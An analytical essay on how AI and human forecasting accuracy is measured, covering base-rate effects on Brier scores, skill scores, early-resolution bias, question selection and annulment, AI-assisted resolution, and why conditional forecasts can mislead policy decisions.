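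| Comparison | Shared questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the best model, 2024 (Karger and colleagues) | 200 | below 0.001 |
| Pros and bot team, first quarter 2025 (Wilson and Bash) | 96 | 0.0007 |
| Pros and bot team, second quarter 2025 (Metaculus) | 93 | 0.00001 |
| Pros and bot team, spring 2026 (Metaculus) | 99 | 0.247 |
| Cassi's system and superforecasters, July 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | None | 0.41 |

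The first three results are good evidence that expert forecasters were better than the AI systems of 2024 and early 2025. None of these contests is similarly good evidence that an AI system has become better than the experts. The Pros finished ahead again in spring and summer 2026, but if the teams were equally good, the Pros would still win both seasons a quarter of the time.

It can be easier to show that one AI system is better than another, because the gaps are sometimes much larger. In early 2025, a bot called twsummerbot averaged 5.5 points, while Metaculus's simple bot running the same model, GPT-4o, averaged −5.5. If the errors in the two averages were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in a thousand trials. Wilson and Bash noticed this gap after surveying 11 developers, but correcting for 11 comparisons raises the p-value only to about 0.01. Twsummerbot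 was very probably the better forecaster on questions like these.

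## What happens to scores when most questions resolve No?

In Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. Metaculus puts the share on its main feed at about 70%. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price near 0% or 100%, so traders considered the answer nearly settled before anyone forecast.

Most questions resolve No mainly because of how they are worded. "Will X happen by this date?" usually asks about a change, and most changes people discuss don't happen within a few months. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found the same pattern in questions written by software. The team works at FutureSearch, which sells forecasts. Its system produced 1,499 questions from news articles and company research, all due by the end of 2025, and 29%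 resolved Yes. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because bodies such as the EU work slowly.

The majority of No resolutions can disappear in a crisis. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dubrawski quotes a rough count by Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus from the Covid-19 pandemic. Between 1 March and 10 July, 54% of the site's yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, compared with a historical average of about 30%.

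### What a constant forecast scores

A forecaster who gives every question the same probability can get a respectable Brier score if that probability is close to the base rate.

| Share resolving Yes | Forecast on every question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 0.221 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 54% | 30% | 0.306 |

The constant forecaster's score of 0.048 is half the 0.096 that the superforecaster panel scored on ForecastBench in 2024, even though the constant forecaster uses no information about any particular event. A low Brier score may therefore show only that most questions resolved No. The last row shows the risk of relying on history. Someone who applied the past average of 30% to the pandemic questions would have done worse than by saying 50% every time.

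The usual correction is a skill score, which compares a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate:

skill score = 1 − forecaster's Brier score / base-rate Brier score.

On the Brier skill score, a perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster who always gives the base rate gets 0, and anyone less accurate than that gets a negative number. In the FutureSearch test, 29.2% of questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 29.2% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.292 × 0.708, or 0.207.

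| Model | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.13 |

Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score of 0.134 was about a third lower than the constant forecaster's. On a set where only 5% of events happen, the same Brier score would give a skill score of −1.8.

A skill score can still overstate a forecaster's ability when the set mixes different kinds of question. Suppose half the questions are about coups with a 5% chance and half are about close elections with a 50% chance. The overall base rate is 27.5%. A forecaster who says 5% for every coup and 50% for every election has a skill score of 0.25 without knowing anything about any particular country. Calculating the baseline separately for each kind of question reduces this score to zero.

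*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) applied the skill score to five models on 300 Kalshi questions, of which 40% resolved Yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a skill score of 0.057, while GPT-5.2 scored −0.799. Nel concludes that most of the models did worse than uninformed guessing, but GPT-5.2 seems to have misunderstood the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was Yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, yet 65.3% of its answers were correct. If it had answered Yes whenever its number was above 50%, it would have been right only about 40% of the time. It must often have answered No and then stated its confidence in No, which the scoring treated as confidence in Yes. The reliability data show a similar but smaller mismatch for the other three models with negative scores.

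### Do AI systems lean towards No?

A system that favours the status quo has an advantage on a set of questions where little changes. Metaculus's standard prompt encourages this by instructing each bot to write down what would happen if nothing changed, and by including the statement that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

The FutureSearch test suggests that such advice can help, because its models' forecasts were too high on average. They averaged between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by its average excess would improve its Brier score by the square of that excess, which is between 0.006 and 0.016, provided no forecast fell below zero. The upper figure is about as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The adjustment would not make the model any better at telling which events would happen, and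 in a period like the pandemic it could have made the score worse.

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, found that people also have a significant tendency to overestimate the chance of Yes. The advice in the prompt may therefore correct a bias that models share with people.

Tests outside forecasting don't show that models lean consistently towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering in English tended to say "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". *OptimismBench* (2026) found that a model's lean can depend on whether the outcome is welcome. Of 16 models, 14 were too optimistic and two, both from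 Anthropic, were too pessimistic. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the base rate.

A tendency to answer "no" is also different from a tendency to predict no change. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of what individual households do, found that three leading models predicted the most common outcome, usually the status quo, more often than households chose it. GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome in every case on five of the nine tasks with fixed categories. But the most common outcome is usually the best single guess, so this is weak evidence about the probabilities the models would have given. The models also predicted stronger responses to policy changes than households reported, so they didn't always underestimate change.

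Nel's accuracy figures imply that GPT-5.2 answered Yes for about 36% of the events that happened and No for about 85% of those that didn't. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 58% and 77%. These calculations use only the yes-or-no answers, so the confusion about confidence doesn't affect them. The models missed many of the events that happened, but that doesn't prove a bias towards No, since a forecaster who is unsure should answer No when fewer than half of the events happen.

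### Why not score only the events that happened?

Wars and coups matter more than quiet months, but scoring forecasters only on the events that occurred rewards those who overstate the risk. Suppose 100 countries each have a 5% chance of a coup, and five coups happen. If only those five countries are scored, a forecaster who said 90% for every country beats one who said 5%, even though 5% was the correct probability for each.

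| Forecast | Brier score, all 100 countries | Brier score, the five coups |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.903 |
| 90% | 0.770 | 0.010 |

If only the five coups are scored, the forecaster who was right about the risk does very badly and the alarmist does very well. A forecaster who said 100% every time would do even better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how this affects public debate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press credited economists who had predicted it with superior ability, without asking how many crises they had predicted that never came.

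Lerch and colleagues show the same reversal with simulated numbers. One forecaster knows the average of the distribution that produces each outcome, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to that average. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has one of 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but few people would claim that coups are.

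A calibration check avoids the problem because it sorts questions by the forecast, so the events given a high probability include the false alarms. For numeric questions, Lerch and colleagues also discuss scoring rules that emphasise extreme values while keeping honesty the best strategy. For instance, an organiser interested in oil shocks could score the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the price exceeding $100, $110 and so on, every month, whatever the price turned out to be. In the simulation, a rule of this kind again ranked the extremist last. It was generally no better than the ordinary log score at detecting which of two forecasters was more accurate, so its main use is to focus the evaluation on the outcomes that matter to the user.

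### Yes can come early, but No has to wait

Analysts can over-represent Yes without meaning to. A question about whether a government will fall this year can resolve Yes in March, but it can't resolve No until the year ends. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes, and the events are spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, about ten questions have resolved, all of them Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 20% for each question then has a Brier score of 0.64, which falls to about 0.16 once the year is over.

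*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured this bias in 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024. Only 35 had been scheduled to resolve after the collection, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of Yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The bias can be much larger in a set with distant deadlines. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* counted 41 questions about the date of some development in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, but this is weak evidence that AI was progressing faster than expected.

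Leaving out any question whose scheduled date hasn't passed, even if its answer is known, prevents this bias. Bosse and colleagues avoided it by resolving all their questions in January 2026, after every deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that grouping questions by how long they actually took to resolve reintroduces the bias, because the quick group then contains too many early Yes answers.

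ForecastBench may be exposed to this bias. Of the superforecasters' 90 market questions from 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. If some of the 57 resolved Yes before a distant deadline while similar questions are still open, the current scores favour whoever gave higher probabilities. Comparing the superforecasters with the market on the same questions removes only the error that both share.

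Early resolution can also distort the forecasts themselves. Sempere and Lawsen describe platforms that average a person's score over the days a question is open. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, the score is the average over only those ten days. Forecasters therefore have a reason to start with probabilities that are too high and lower them later.

### Balancing the questions

The crudest way to balance a set is to delete No questions until half of the remaining ones resolve Yes. This rewards alarm in the same way as scoring only the coups, though less severely. If each Yes question counts w times as much as a No question, a forecaster who believes the chance is q gets the best expected Brier score by stating

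wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If 5% of the events in a question set happen, weighting the scores so that Yes and No outcomes count equally overall makes each Yes count 19 times as much as each No. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance would then get the best expected score by saying 50%. The organiser therefore has to balance the questions before knowing the answers.

Asking each question in both directions balances Yes and No resolutions, since exactly one of "Will the government fall?" and "Will the government survive?" resolves Yes. A forecaster who gives 5% to the first and 95% to the second has the same squared error on both, so the average Brier score doesn't change. But the constant baseline's score rises to 0.25. If 5% of governments fall, a forecaster who gives these two answers for every government gets a skill score of 0.81 just for knowing that governments usually survive.

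Negated questions are more useful for finding a bias towards the word Yes or No. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used 175 pairs of forecasting questions to measure the gap between the probability a model gives an event and one minus the probability it gives the event's negation. A model that gives 30% to an event and 60% to its negation has a gap of 10 points. Averaging 30% with the 40% implied by the second answer gives 35%, which cancels a bias towards No if it is the same size in both answers.

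A model's lean toward "no" can depend on how researchers obtain its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests statements about labels, not future events. Probabilities taken from the first word of Qwen3.8-27B's answer implied "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When a model stated its probabilities in words, they implied "no" to both in only ten pairs and "yes" to both in 47.

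Another approach is to pair a true claim with a similar false one. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific findings in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. In one pair, GPT-5.4 answered No to a real result about opioid drugs on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely, then answered Yes to the altered version. After correction for any lean towards Yes or No, none of the six models scored above 52.6%. Wu and colleagues note that always answering No would have scored 57%, but that figure is uncorrected. With the same correction it should be 50%, so the models were close to chance and not clearly worse than a constant answer.

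For numeric series, organisers can set a threshold near the middle of the expected range. Instead of asking whether petrol will reach $8 a gallon, they can choose a price that forecasters think it has an even chance of exceeding. A constant forecast then scores no better than 0.25. But if the question is whether a share price will exceed its expected value, even an excellent forecaster may do little better than that. Events such as coups have no threshold to adjust, and a set without unlikely events can't show whether a system distinguishes a 1% risk from a 10% one.

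Keeping the unlikely questions but reporting results separately by prior probability avoids this loss. The prior has to come from something known in advance, such as the market price. When Dominus grouped ForecastBench's forecasts this way, the average entry did best relative to the market price where that price was most uncertain, by 0.035 Brier points compared with the near-certain questions. An entry has almost no room to beat the price on near-certain questions and plenty of room to do worse, so including them lowers everyone's Brier score while still penalising systems that overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

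Open-ended questions have no default answer of No, so a forecaster can't do well on them by betting that nothing will happen. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles to train a model. Their example is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. But because software wrote the question from an article about the outcome, a forecaster could tell from the wording that somebody would be confirmed, which may have been the hardest part to foresee.

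## Which public questions are left out because they are hard to resolve?

Suppose a diplomat wants to know whether a country's democracy is weakening. Nobody can score a forecast of that until a question writer specifies a date, a threshold and a source, and each one excludes part of what the diplomat was worried about.

A resolution date such as the end of 2027 leaves out damage that takes longer to show. For example, a government might appoint loyal judges in 2027 but not need a favour from them until the 2029 election.

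The question writer also needs to set a threshold for "weakening". If a research institute rates the country at 62 out of 100, the writer might ask whether the score will fall below 58. A fall to 59 would then count the same as no fall. Changes within the score can also cancel out, so a crackdown on newspapers might not change the total if the institute raises its rating for voter turnout in the same year.

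Once the writer names the institute as the source, forecasters have to predict what a small group of researchers will publish about the country. That depends partly on the researchers' methods and on when they stop collecting evidence.

The writer could drop the index and ask whether the government will postpone October's election. People on all sides would accept the answer, but the question would resolve No both for a healthy democracy and for a government that jailed its main opponent and then held the vote on time.

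### Rigour and relevance

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for scientists and technology executives, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question resolves within a set time and has an indisputable answer, while a relevant one bears on something policymakers care about, such as the eurozone's stability or Vladimir Putin's intentions. Tournaments can't use questions that large, and the ones they can use tend to concern small things. Spanish bond yields, for example, are easy to look up but are weak evidence of whether the euro will survive.

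Tetlock acknowledged that critics compare tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He said researchers had worked out how to measure accuracy but had done much less on measuring the quality of a question.

Some important questions are easy to resolve, such as what a central bank will do at its next interest-rate decision or whether a prime minister will lose office. The questions left out are mostly about slow changes, motives, secret actions and whether a policy was wise. A forecaster could judge all of these poorly and still have an excellent record on resolved questions.

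### What platforms and data sources supply

Prediction markets list what people want to bet on. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 357,359 Polymarket markets on sports, 243,242 on cryptocurrencies and 46,883 on politics. Most of the cryptocurrency markets were about whether a price would reach a certain level or range. Politics was closer to the other two in trading volume, so the number of markets understates traders' interest in it.

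The mix of questions also changes with the news. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found that politics and sports were the leading topics on Polymarket during a period that included a US election. Two research teams sampling the same site a year apart could test their models on very different subjects.

Paleka and colleagues note that many questions on Manifold are personal, such as "Will I go to the gym today?", and that questions on prediction markets in general lean towards American politics, economics and sport.

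Organisers who generate questions from data series depend on what somebody already counts. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 early ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from the conflict database ACLED. The breakdown puts 335 questions under politics and governance, all from markets or forecasting platforms and none from the five data sources. Conflict counts and economic series matter to governments, but they don't cover coalition talks, court rulings or constitutional changes.

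The table compares five sets of questions. Their topic labels differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Question set | Source | Largest topic | Politics or nearest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 6,402 early questions | Paleka and colleagues | Security and defence, 52% | Politics and governance, 5% |
| Metaculus bot tournament, 113 yes-or-no questions from the second quarter of 2025 | Murphy | Domestic politics, 31% | Domestic politics, 31% |
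| KalshiBench, 300 questions | Nel | Sports, 28% | Politics and elections, 26% |
| Polymarket, five largest topics | *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* | Sports, 52% | Politics, 7% |
| FutureSearch, 1,499 machine-written questions | Bosse and colleagues | Regulatory and policy actions, 22% | US government and public policy, 13% |

The Metaculus set is the closest to the questions a foreign ministry might ask, since another 26% of its questions were about geopolitics and conflict. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus lists 17 topics, from elections and law to space and cryptocurrencies, but doesn't give the number of questions on each.

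### What resolves in time

Organisers want results within months, and AI developers want them sooner. Most of the 113 Metaculus questions had one to eight weeks to run, and Nel's sample covers 46 days. The spring 2026 tournament's questions all resolved between January and May. Questions in the human tournament that produced the superforecasters had longer horizons, generally between one month and one year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

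ForecastBench asks about dates up to ten years away, but its long-range forecasts can't affect anyone's score yet. Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and these were mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons.

Limiting questions to a short horizon also favours events that people can foresee. In a later session of *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock said that when he had asked experts about events five years away, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. So a system with an excellent record on two-month questions might have no advantage on five-year questions, and the experts it beat might have none either.

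Several organisers also remove questions that look too easy. The superforecasters' tournament chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. This makes each question more informative, but it excludes questions about, say, a 2% risk of war or financial collapse, which governments pay people to monitor.

ForecastGym, the archive of recorded search results, applies many of these filters together, and the diplomat's question about democracy would have failed almost all of them. Tao and colleagues took Polymarket and Kalshi questions that closed in 48 hours to 14 days, and dropped any with a price below 10% or above 90%. A language model then removed questions with vague rules or hard-to-verify outcomes. After the events, the researchers excluded questions with disputed or ambiguous rulings.

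### Annulled questions

Some questions pass every check and are still annulled. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament, and Bosse and colleagues put its historical rate at about 8%. Annulment can remove the most contested events, because the criteria are more likely to leave the outcome unclear for a messy ceasefire or a half-implemented law than for a published inflation figure.

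In the spring, Metaculus annulled only one of the 100 questions that the Pros also answered, compared with 29 of the other 227. It chose the Pros' questions largely at random, and a random draw would almost never produce so large a difference. Perhaps the Pros' questions got more careful editing, or ten experts discussing a question for three days noticed problems while somebody could still fix them. If so, more human attention could prevent much of the ambiguity in ordinary tournaments. The Pros' questions had more problems in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus annulled four of the 100 and could not match three others with the bots' versions.

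### Does the mix of topics change the result?

Nel's Kalshi data suggest that it does. He gives Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score for most topics. The number of questions that resolved Yes in each topic shows what always forecasting that topic's base rate would have scored. He gives no score for politics or companies, but their combined average can be calculated from the overall score and the other topics' scores.

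| Topic | Questions | Base-rate forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Sports | 83 | 0.227 | 0.193 |
| Elections | 24 | 0.165 | 0.172 |
| Politics and companies | 85 | 0.246 | 0.265 |

Claude's lowest score among these topics was on elections, but only five of the 24 election questions resolved Yes, and forecasting the base rate every time would have done slightly better. Claude beat the base rate on entertainment and sports, but not on elections, politics or companies. The samples are small, so Claude may be better at politics than these figures suggest, but its small overall lead over the base rate came mainly from sports and entertainment questions.

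In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and kept 392 after filtering. To balance the topics, they tested four models on 25 questions from each of six topics. Without news, the models picked the right answer on 84% to 88% of geopolitics questions but only 40% to 56% of finance questions. Part of the difference may be due to base rates, since a model can do well on geopolitics by predicting that little will change.

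The ranking of the models also varied by topic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 17 of the 25 entertainment questions right and GPT-5 got 13, while on finance GPT-5 led by 14 to 11. Which model ranked higher overall would therefore depend on the test's mix of entertainment and finance questions. But leads of three or four questions could be luck, so the study is better evidence that difficulty varies by topic than that the best model varies by topic.

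The effect of access to news varied by topic. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but cut DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. News could also mislead a model on public affairs. When asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, one model correctly answered No without news, but switched to Yes after reading headlines that described such a rise as likely.

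In April 2026, whether AI systems or superforecasters led on ForecastBench depended on the type of question. A Google DeepMind model scored above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard's dataset questions, but the best AI system on market questions scored 4.5 Brier Index points below them. The gap on market questions had closed by the summer.

Good Judgment regards some market questions as data look-ups, including those about casualty counts in continuing wars and commodity prices on a given date. That description fits casualty counts less well than it fits temperature records. A database may settle whether a border conflict kills 100 soldiers, but forecasting the number requires judging whether the two governments will escalate.

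### When the ruling is wrong

Forecasts are scored against the recorded answer, which is sometimes wrong. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, where real money depends on the ruling, has repeatedly had mistaken or controversial resolutions.

Errors do the most damage to confident forecasters. If a ruling is wrong with chance e, someone who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by stating

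p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which is the chance that the ruling will be Yes. With an error rate of 2%, a forecaster who is certain that something won't happen should say 2%. The adjustment looks trivial, but it matters a great deal under logarithmic scoring. Suppose the Pros give an event 0.5%, the bots give it 3%, it doesn't happen, and the organiser mistakenly rules Yes. The bots gain 100 × ln(0.03/0.005), or 179 points. Over 99 questions that adds 1.8 points to their average, more than the 1.25 points that separated the teams in spring 2026.

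Organisers increasingly use AI systems to resolve questions because people take longer. Bosse and colleagues found that an expert with AI help took an average of 13 minutes per question, so their 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. They instead used three copies of an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, and added one running Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the three disagreed.

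An expert who checked 100 of the rulings found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions should have been annulled. The system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, while the expert's rate of three in 100 suggests that about 45 should have been.

AI resolvers have most trouble establishing that something didn't happen when newspapers would not have covered it either way. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain executive orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on search results instead of working through the sanctions database. A big event such as an American attack on Greenland is easier to rule out, since a lack of news coverage is good evidence that it didn't happen.

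Scores may also be inflated when a model helps to mark its own forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro was both the most accurate forecaster in this test and the main resolver. If it tends to miss the same obscure events in both roles, it will forecast No, wrongly resolve the question as No, and score well. Given the low error rate, the effect here was probably small, but using another developer's model as the resolver would reduce the risk.

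### Building a large question out of small ones

Tetlock's proposed remedy is the question cluster, a set of small resolvable questions that together bear on a large one. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask, for example, about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, pressure on a Philippine outpost in the South China Sea, defence spending and drone sales. Good Judgment uses the method with clients. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives the example of a business that wants to know about "market conditions". The average US tariff on Chinese imports on a given date is a good question but covers only part of this, so a cluster adds questions about other parts.

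Tetlock suggested using likelihood ratios to connect the small questions to the large one. Suppose analysts think a naval clash this year has a 30% chance if China is becoming more aggressive and a 15% chance if it isn't. A clash would then double the odds that China is becoming more aggressive, raising the probability from 50% to 67% for someone who started at 50%. A year without a clash would multiply the odds by 0.70/0.85, lowering that person's probability to 45%.

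A second indicator with the same ratio would raise the probability from 67% to 80%, but only if it were independent of the first. If the clash caused a rise in defence spending, counting both would overstate the evidence. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* proposes modelling such connections with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on other events.

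At the same seminar, Margaret Levi objected that each Chinese action might be a response to a particular situation and reveal nothing about what the country would do on a major issue. Tetlock agreed that the answers to a cluster of questions don't prove the larger claim, but thought they could tip a debate. He later said there was some evidence that clustering would work, but didn't describe it.

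Bosse and colleagues tested a related idea. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers call this significant, but the improvement disappeared in 5.6% of resamples, and the extra research took place two days later, so some of the gain may have come from newer information. The larger questions also had definite answers, which the Chinese example lacks. Even if an AI system forecast every indicator in that example perfectly, nobody could score the conclusion it drew from them.

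Tetlock described two ways of dealing with questions that are hard to resolve. Opposing camps could each write ten or twenty questions they expected to answer better than their rivals, and a camp that won on both lists would have a strong claim to the better theory. He admitted that famous commentators have little to gain from such a contest, because their followers already expect them to win. The other idea, which he credited to Drazen Prelec of MIT, is to forecast the verdict of an expert panel, for example on whether Russia was more aggressive in 2016 than in 2015. That gives a question about a vague concept a definite answer on a set date, but the test then measures agreement with the panel.

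### Asking officials what they need to know

Good Judgment says it gets its topics from decision-makers and wants public contests to do the same, because questions chosen any other way "risk becoming a parlor game". The company sells this service and presents no results for its proposal. The superforecasters' tournament is a partial precedent. According to Tetlock, the US intelligence community wrote the questions at first, then handed the work to his team's political scientists in the third year.

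Having officials say which topics matter would reduce the share of questions about football and bitcoin, but their questions would still need a date, a threshold and a source. A typical question from that tournament was whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013, which is much narrower than whether China is preparing for war. Officials might also avoid nominating questions whose answers could embarrass them.

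### Writing questions by machine

Generating questions automatically removes the limit on how many can be written. For the FutureSearch set, Bosse and colleagues had language-model agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,000 news articles and 500 company analyses. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it, and about 11% were kept. The topics are much closer to government work than Polymarket's. They include 168 questions on international security and 150 on court cases, but only 29 on elections and votes.

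Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted about 75%. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. From the expert's check of 100 rulings, the team estimates that about 4% of its questions need annulment, with an interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. That interval includes Metaculus's rate of about 8%, so the check does not firmly support the team's claim to do better than Metaculus.

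Chandak and colleagues generated 744,963 draft questions from news articles and kept 52,183. The model that checked the drafts rejected 60% of them at the first stage, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. The researchers later removed questions with numeric answers.

Using AI to write questions can make the selection problem worse. The FutureSearch system kept a question only if a checker was "very certain" that another AI agent could resolve it, so questions that need an interview, a paper archive or an informed reading of a law are likely to disappear. Systems that draw questions from the news also miss developments that reporters overlook. Good Judgment says that in its own trials, AI systems assumed the existence of data that nobody publishes and missed the political context that would have made a question useful. It gives no figures and has an interest in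 humans continuing to write questions.

### Weighting by importance

An organiser could also keep an unbalanced set of questions and give the important ones more weight. ForecastBench already does something similar by giving dataset and market questions half the score each, however many there are of each. Metaculus's bot tournament weights questions for a different reason, to stop related ones from counting several times.

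Fixed weights don't discourage honest forecasts, provided the organiser sets them before the outcomes are known, but unequal weights reduce the evidence behind the score. If a set has 90 questions about sport and ten about coups, giving each sport question a weight of one and each coup question a weight of nine makes the two topics count equally. The effective number of questions is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 180²/900, or 36. The weighted score is more relevant, but it rests on almost two thirds less evidence than a score that weights all 100 questions equally.

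People would also disagree about the weights. A finance ministry and a human rights group would weight a question about bond yields very differently, and could reasonably prefer different AI systems based on the same forecasts. If the set contains only questions about election dates, the diplomat couldn't use it to find out which system is better at judging whether a democracy is weakening, however the questions were weighted.

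## Can forecasts of what a policy would do be scored?

A minister who learns that unemployment will probably rise next year still doesn't know whether repealing a tariff would help. To find out, the ministry could pose two conditional questions, one asking whether unemployment will be above 6% in December if parliament repeals the tariff, and the other asking the same if the tariff stays. Once parliament has decided, only one question can resolve. The organiser voids the other, so nobody gets a score for it, and a prediction market refunds its traders.

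In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind, a forecasting company, for conditional forecasts of this kind. According to *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, the forecasters estimated five US indicators, including Covid deaths, GDP and the S&P 500, for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. They made one set of estimates assuming Donald Trump would win that year's election and another assuming he would lose. Trump lost, so the forecasts for a Trump victory could never be checked against outcomes.

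Even a perfectly accurate pair of conditional forecasts can lead to the wrong conclusion about a policy. Organisations use conditional questions because they seem to show which policy works best. The Forecasting Research Institute lists them among its methods for identifying promising policies. Before a tournament on climate policy, Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus told the Federation of American Scientists that conditional forecasts would make the relative value of policy actions "unmistakably clear" (*Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*).

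### Accurate forecasts that mislead the minister

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession next year. Parliament will repeal the tariff with a chance of 80% if there is a recession, because voters will be demanding lower prices, and 20% if there isn't. Unemployment will be high with a chance of 70% in a recession and 20% otherwise. Repeal has no effect on unemployment at all. In 1,000 such years, the results would be:

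| | Tariff repealed | Tariff kept |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a recession | 240 | 60 |
| Years without a recession | 140 | 560 |
| Years with high unemployment | 196 | 154 |
| Share with high unemployment | 52% | 25% |

The correct conditional forecasts are therefore 52% with repeal and 25% without. They differ only because repeal is a sign that a recession has arrived, and the recession raises unemployment. Statisticians call the recession a confounder, because it affects both the policy and the outcome. A minister who saw the forecasts might well conclude, wrongly, that repeal would put people out of work.

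The distortion can make a helpful policy look harmful. If repeal cut the risk of high unemployment by ten percentage points, with or without a recession, the correct forecast would still be higher with repeal (42%) than without it (25%).

Scoring makes this worse because, when repeal has no effect, it penalizes the forecaster who would help the minister most. That forecaster would say 35% for both questions, since that is the overall chance of high unemployment whatever parliament does. The forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.017 worse than that of someone who said 52% and 25%, which is about the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench in March 2026. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because a proper scoring rule rewards the true conditional probabilities, which are 52% and 25%. Alexander argues that no resolution criteria can make a conditional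 market express the causal claim that people usually have in mind.

The 2020 questions had the same weakness. A surge in Covid deaths before the vote could have both hurt Trump's chances and raised the eventual death toll, so a higher forecast of deaths if he lost would not have meant that his opponent's policies would cause more deaths.

### Adding conditions

If the minister knows about the confounder, she can ask separately about what happens with and without a recession. Whether or not she repeals, the chance of high unemployment is 70% in a recession and 20% otherwise. Weighting these by the 30% chance of a recession gives 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35% for both choices, which is correct.

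Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute similarly described causal forecasts to Astral Codex Ten as combinations of many conditional forecasts. A forecaster could add further conditions, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, so the minister would need 2,048 forecasts to compare repeal with no repeal. No human team would make that many, but having an AI system do it may cost only somewhat more. At least one company tries something similar, although Astral Codex Ten reports no known studies of how well it works.

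Such a study would be difficult because only one of the 2,048 forecasts would ever resolve. The method also depends on choosing the right conditions. Leaving out a confounder distorts the answer, and including a consequence of the policy removes part of the policy's real effect. For example, if repeal prevented some recessions by making imports cheaper, comparing recession years only with other recession years would hide that benefit.

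FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, tries to avoid confounding by restricting the decisions it forecasts. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* accepts that conditional questions measure correlation, but claims that its system gives causal forecasts if one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. The company's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* therefore tells customers to use this tool when they control the condition themselves, such as when choosing a vendor.

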